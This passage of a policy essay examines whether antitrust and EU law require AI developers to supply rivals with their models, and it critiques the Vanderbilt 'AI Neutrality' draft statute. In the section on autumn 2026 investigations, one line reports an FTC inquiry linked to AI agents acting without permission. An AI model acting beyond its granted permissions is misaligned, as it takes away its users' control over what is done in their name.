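Even a customer that had lost existing access would still have to show monopoly power, which American courts seldom find in a company with less than half the market. Courts have also read *Aspen* narrowly. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, which had withdrawn Windows interfaces that a competing word processor relied on. The court found no evidence that Microsoft had given up short-term profits to exclude its rival. A developer that cuts off a competing coding agent and wins over its users could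 likewise argue that it gave up no short-term profits.

Congress could still create a stronger duty. The duties on American telephone companies came mainly from communications law, and courts would probably have imposed much less under antitrust law alone.

### Abuse of dominance in the EU

European law puts more responsibility on powerful companies. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position, and dominance is a lower standard than monopoly under American law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, explain how it will enforce this rule against companies that exclude competitors. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) reports that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share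 but does not rule it out. Crofts (2026), in *Large companies get new EU guidance on abusing market power*, calls this a "safe harbor" for smaller companies.

Anthropic's estimated share of API spending is 40 percent, but that figure isn't conclusive because the Commission would first have to define the market. Anthropic's share would be smaller if the market included open-weight models that firms run themselves, and larger if it included only models that can find difficult security flaws.

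If a developer were dominant, a customer would next have to show that the refusal was abusive. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company generally has to supply a rival only if the input is indispensable and a refusal would eliminate competition. The EU's top court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had not made the system work with an app for finding charging stations. The court held that a refusal can be abusive even if the platform isn't indispensable, if its owner built it for other companies' use as well as its own.

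The judgment also bears on safety, because Google could justify its refusal if connecting the app would compromise the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop a way to connect the app within a reasonable time, and it could charge for doing so. A dominant company has to prove that such an objective justification is genuine and proportionate. The new guidelines contain "extensive guidance" on justifications, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026), though they bind only the Commission.

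Suppose Anthropic were dominant and a company complained that it couldn't use Mythos 5 in a scanner. Anthropic could probably justify refusing to let the scanner's customers write open prompts. It would find it harder to justify a long refusal of a tool as narrow as Claude Security, because it had already solved the same problem for that product. The dispute would then be about how long a delay is reasonable. It is also debatable whether Anthropic built a restricted model for other companies to use, even though it sells its general models to almost anyone.

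### What the Digital Markets Act covers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets the EU act without first proving an abuse. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines, operating systems and app stores. For example, gatekeepers must not favour their own products in search rankings, and they must let other companies use the same operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own services use.

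Foundation models are not on the DMA's list of services. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission decided not to extend the law to generative AI, even though the law's self-preferencing rules would suit the problem well. The DMA can still affect AI inside a service it already covers. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google should give competing AI providers access to Android features that Gemini uses. But the DMA does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to sell a scanner company the model behind their own scanner.

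### What regulators were investigating in autumn 2026

The best-known inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 was about risks to consumers. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating both companies and other AI laboratories, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). Because the FTC enforces both consumer and competition law, the inquiry could be mistaken for a competition case. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) links it to reports of AI agents acting without permission.

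The European Commission's new powers over AI models are also about safety, and they don't give customers a right to buy a model. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover under the AI Act (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

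The competition inquiries were about other parts of the industry. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes three of them, which appear below with the two safety matters:

| Authority | Target | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Risks to consumers |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Model developers | Dangerous models |
| FTC, reportedly | Arm, which licenses chip designs | Using control of those designs while selling its own data-centre chips |
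| US Justice Department | Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face | Control over how open models reach developers |
| European competition regulators | The same purchase | Whether Nvidia will keep Hugging Face open to other chip makers |

The Arm inquiry is the closest parallel, because Arm supplies companies that it also competes with. The Hugging Face deal is indirectly relevant because, if Nvidia made open-weight models harder to get or to run on other companies' chips, customers who lost access to a closed model would have fewer alternatives. But no US or EU authority appears to be investigating whether a model developer gives its own applications better access than it gives customers.

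### Was Project Glasswing an unlawful agreement?

Singh argues in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, that the group with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. That section covers agreements between companies, so a complainant would not have to prove that Anthropic has a monopoly.

Singh's first concern is that sharing technical information and best practices could lead members to coordinate in other ways. The second is that a group of powerful companies has shut out its rivals. For instance, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while other browser makers could not, and CrowdStrike got access that smaller security firms lacked. Singh also doubts that the danger justified so much secrecy. OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, but the large-scale harm people expected never came.

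The argument about exclusion is incomplete, because an unlawful boycott requires an agreement to exclude and Singh gives no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike helped choose the other members. If Anthropic chose them alone, the exclusion was one supplier's decision and falls under the much weaker duty described in *Trinko*. Anthropic has also admitted many more organisations since April and opened an application scheme, so the group is less exclusive than it was.

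The concern about sharing information is stronger, but it depends on what members share. Details of a software flaw are unlikely to help companies fix prices, while product plans or customer lists might. US authorities have said since 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collective safety work than those calling for an exemption suggest.

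Singh proposes a modest remedy, in which Anthropic could describe the project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The department could examine how long the exclusivity lasts and whether members use the model only to fix flaws. It handled such requests quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The department could still bring a case later, but the letter would put an outsider's view of Glasswing on record.

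Developers could face similar questions if they coordinated their access rules. A shared identity check would save applicants time. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on which customers to refuse, a firm rejected by one could not turn to the other, and the agreement could be an unlawful boycott. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson was sceptical in September about AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

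### The case for a neutrality law

Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, want legislators to close the gap that antitrust law leaves. They note that nine in ten companies in a summer 2025 group at the startup incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Internet providers, Amazon and Google Search have all used control of one service to disadvantage competitors in another. Ramzanali and Wheeler expect model developers to do the same and want rules in place before that happens.

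The history is persuasive evidence about incentives. The startup figures are weaker, because depending on three suppliers is much less dangerous if a startup can switch between them. A law could still help a firm that can't switch quickly, and antitrust cases usually take years. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to FTC rules, which they expect companies to challenge in court.

### The Vanderbilt statute, clause by clause

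The sample law in Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in January 2026, has five clauses.

**Clause (a)** is the general rule against unreasonable discrimination, borrowed from the Communications Act of 1934. It covers model versions, so a scanner company could complain if it couldn't get Mythos. It also covers customers that the developer owns, has invested in or partners with.

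The proposal is clearly meant to include the developer's own products, but its wording may miss some of them. Claude Code, for example, is made by Anthropic's own staff. Since it isn't a separate company and may not be billed, a lawyer could argue that it isn't a "customer". One sentence in the definitions could fix this. Equal prices would also do little by themselves, as with BT.

**Clause (b)** bans specific practices, including charging customers to switch models, favouring affiliates when computing power is scarce, and using customers' private business information to compete with them. Most of these bans are sensible, but unlike the general rule, they apply even when the conduct is reasonable. A developer that gave a partner hospital extra computing power during a cyberattack might break the law. The clause also forbids bundling a model with any product "not required" to provide the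 model. Read literally, that could outlaw a subscription that includes both a chatbot and a coding agent.

**Clause (c)** requires developers to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. It doesn't require performance figures, audits or reasons for individual refusals, so customers could not check whether the developer's own product followed the published terms.

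**Clause (d)** lists exceptions. A developer need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain government lists. It may also obey other laws and court orders, an exception that would probably have covered the June 2026 directive on foreign nationals. The security exception, discussed below, doesn't work as written.

**Clause (e)** defines the terms and sets no size threshold, so a five-person startup selling a small model would have the same duties as Google. Its definition of a foundation model is so broad that an ordinary spam filter might qualify. The proposal leaves enforcement to legislators and suggests the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency.

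### Repairing the security exception

Under clause (d), nothing in the law requires a developer to do the things the clause lists. That wording makes sense for serving a foreign adversary, but the third item is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", so read literally, the law doesn't require developers to protect against malicious activity. The law never expressly allows them to refuse a customer on safety grounds.

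This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, since the paper calls for an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A court might still allow safety refusals by deciding that they aren't "unreasonable" discrimination. But a developer would risk a court disagreeing each time it refused someone, and that reasoning wouldn't apply to the flat bans in clause (b).

The DMA avoids the problem in its rule on operating systems, which does not prevent a gatekeeper from taking "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect them. A clearer exception for AI models could use the same test:

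> Nothing in this section prevents a provider from refusing, limiting or delaying access to a model, or from applying safeguards, if the provider shows that (A) the measure is strictly necessary and proportionate to reduce a specific risk of serious harm from misuse or theft of the model; (B) it has published its criteria and applies them to its own products; (C) a customer that meets the criteria gets equivalent access within 60 days of qualifying, or of the day the provider's own product team got access, whichever is later; and (D) it has given the customer written reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. In an emergency, the provider may act first and give its reasons within three working days.

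Mythos 5 in August 2026 is a good test, because Anthropic used it in Claude Security while most outside scanner companies had no way to apply for it:

| Request for Mythos 5 | Result under the Vanderbilt draft | Result under the clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public wants to write prompts | Anthropic can probably refuse, but must argue that refusal is reasonable | Anthropic can refuse |
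| A scanner company wants to show its users the model's raw answers | Unclear | Anthropic can refuse until the company limits the output |
| A scanner company meets every condition that Claude Security meets | Anthropic probably has to supply it at once | Anthropic has up to 60 days |
| A scanner company meets the conditions, but Anthropic dislikes the competition | Refusal is probably unlawful | The exception doesn't apply, so refusal is probably unlawful |

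The new wording is stricter than the draft because a developer that never published its criteria could not use the exception, but more lenient because it permits a short head start. The exception would not cover a refusal based only on a contract term against building competing models, so a developer would have to defend such a refusal under the general rule.

Courts would still have to decide what "serious harm" means and whether a less restrictive safeguard would have worked. Few judges could evaluate a safety classifier, so the law would need an expert body to advise them or hear disputes first.

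### Could a duty to supply make developers less careful?

The strongest objection to an access duty is that it could penalize developers for being cautious. Suppose a developer is unsure about a customer. If it refuses access, it has a 30 percent chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $10 million, an expected cost of $3 million. If it grants access, there is a 2 percent chance of a serious attack that would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $1 billion. The developer grants access because its own expected cost is only $2 million, even though the expected cost to everyone else is $20 million. These figures are invented, but developers will often bear only part of the damage from an attack.

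If a clear safety exception cuts the developer's chance of losing the lawsuit to 5 percent, refusing costs $500,000 on average and becomes the cheaper choice.

A developer might also respond by keeping a model out of its own products, since the statute covers customers but not internal research. Defenders would then get Mythos neither in Claude Security nor in a competing scanner. The 60-day head start reduces this risk, because the developer could still launch first. But a developer that thought no outside company could handle the model safely might still withhold it.

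More access doesn't have to mean weak security, however. Lawrence points out that America's three large mobile networks together answer thousands of law-enforcement requests a day, and that smaller networks also answer such requests. Having many companies and access points has not prevented effective cooperation, although that cooperation took decades of legislation and investment. The comparison has limits, because police often use telephone records after a crime, while one misuse of a powerful model could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

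Other critics doubt that competition enforcers should make these decisions. Meador, an FTC commissioner, argues that antitrust enforcement is not meant to "micromanage market outcomes". The statute would require extensive, detailed supervision if every difference in speed or timing could lead to a dispute. Legislators could limit the statute to developers above a certain size whose products compete with their customers', and to differences large enough to affect which product people choose.

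At present, a developer usually faces no legal risk when it refuses access to a competitor, so it may be more cautious with rivals than the danger requires. Large damages for every wrong refusal would make it too willing to grant access. A regulator could instead order access when the developer had made an honest mistake about safety, and award damages only when the developer had no real safety concern.
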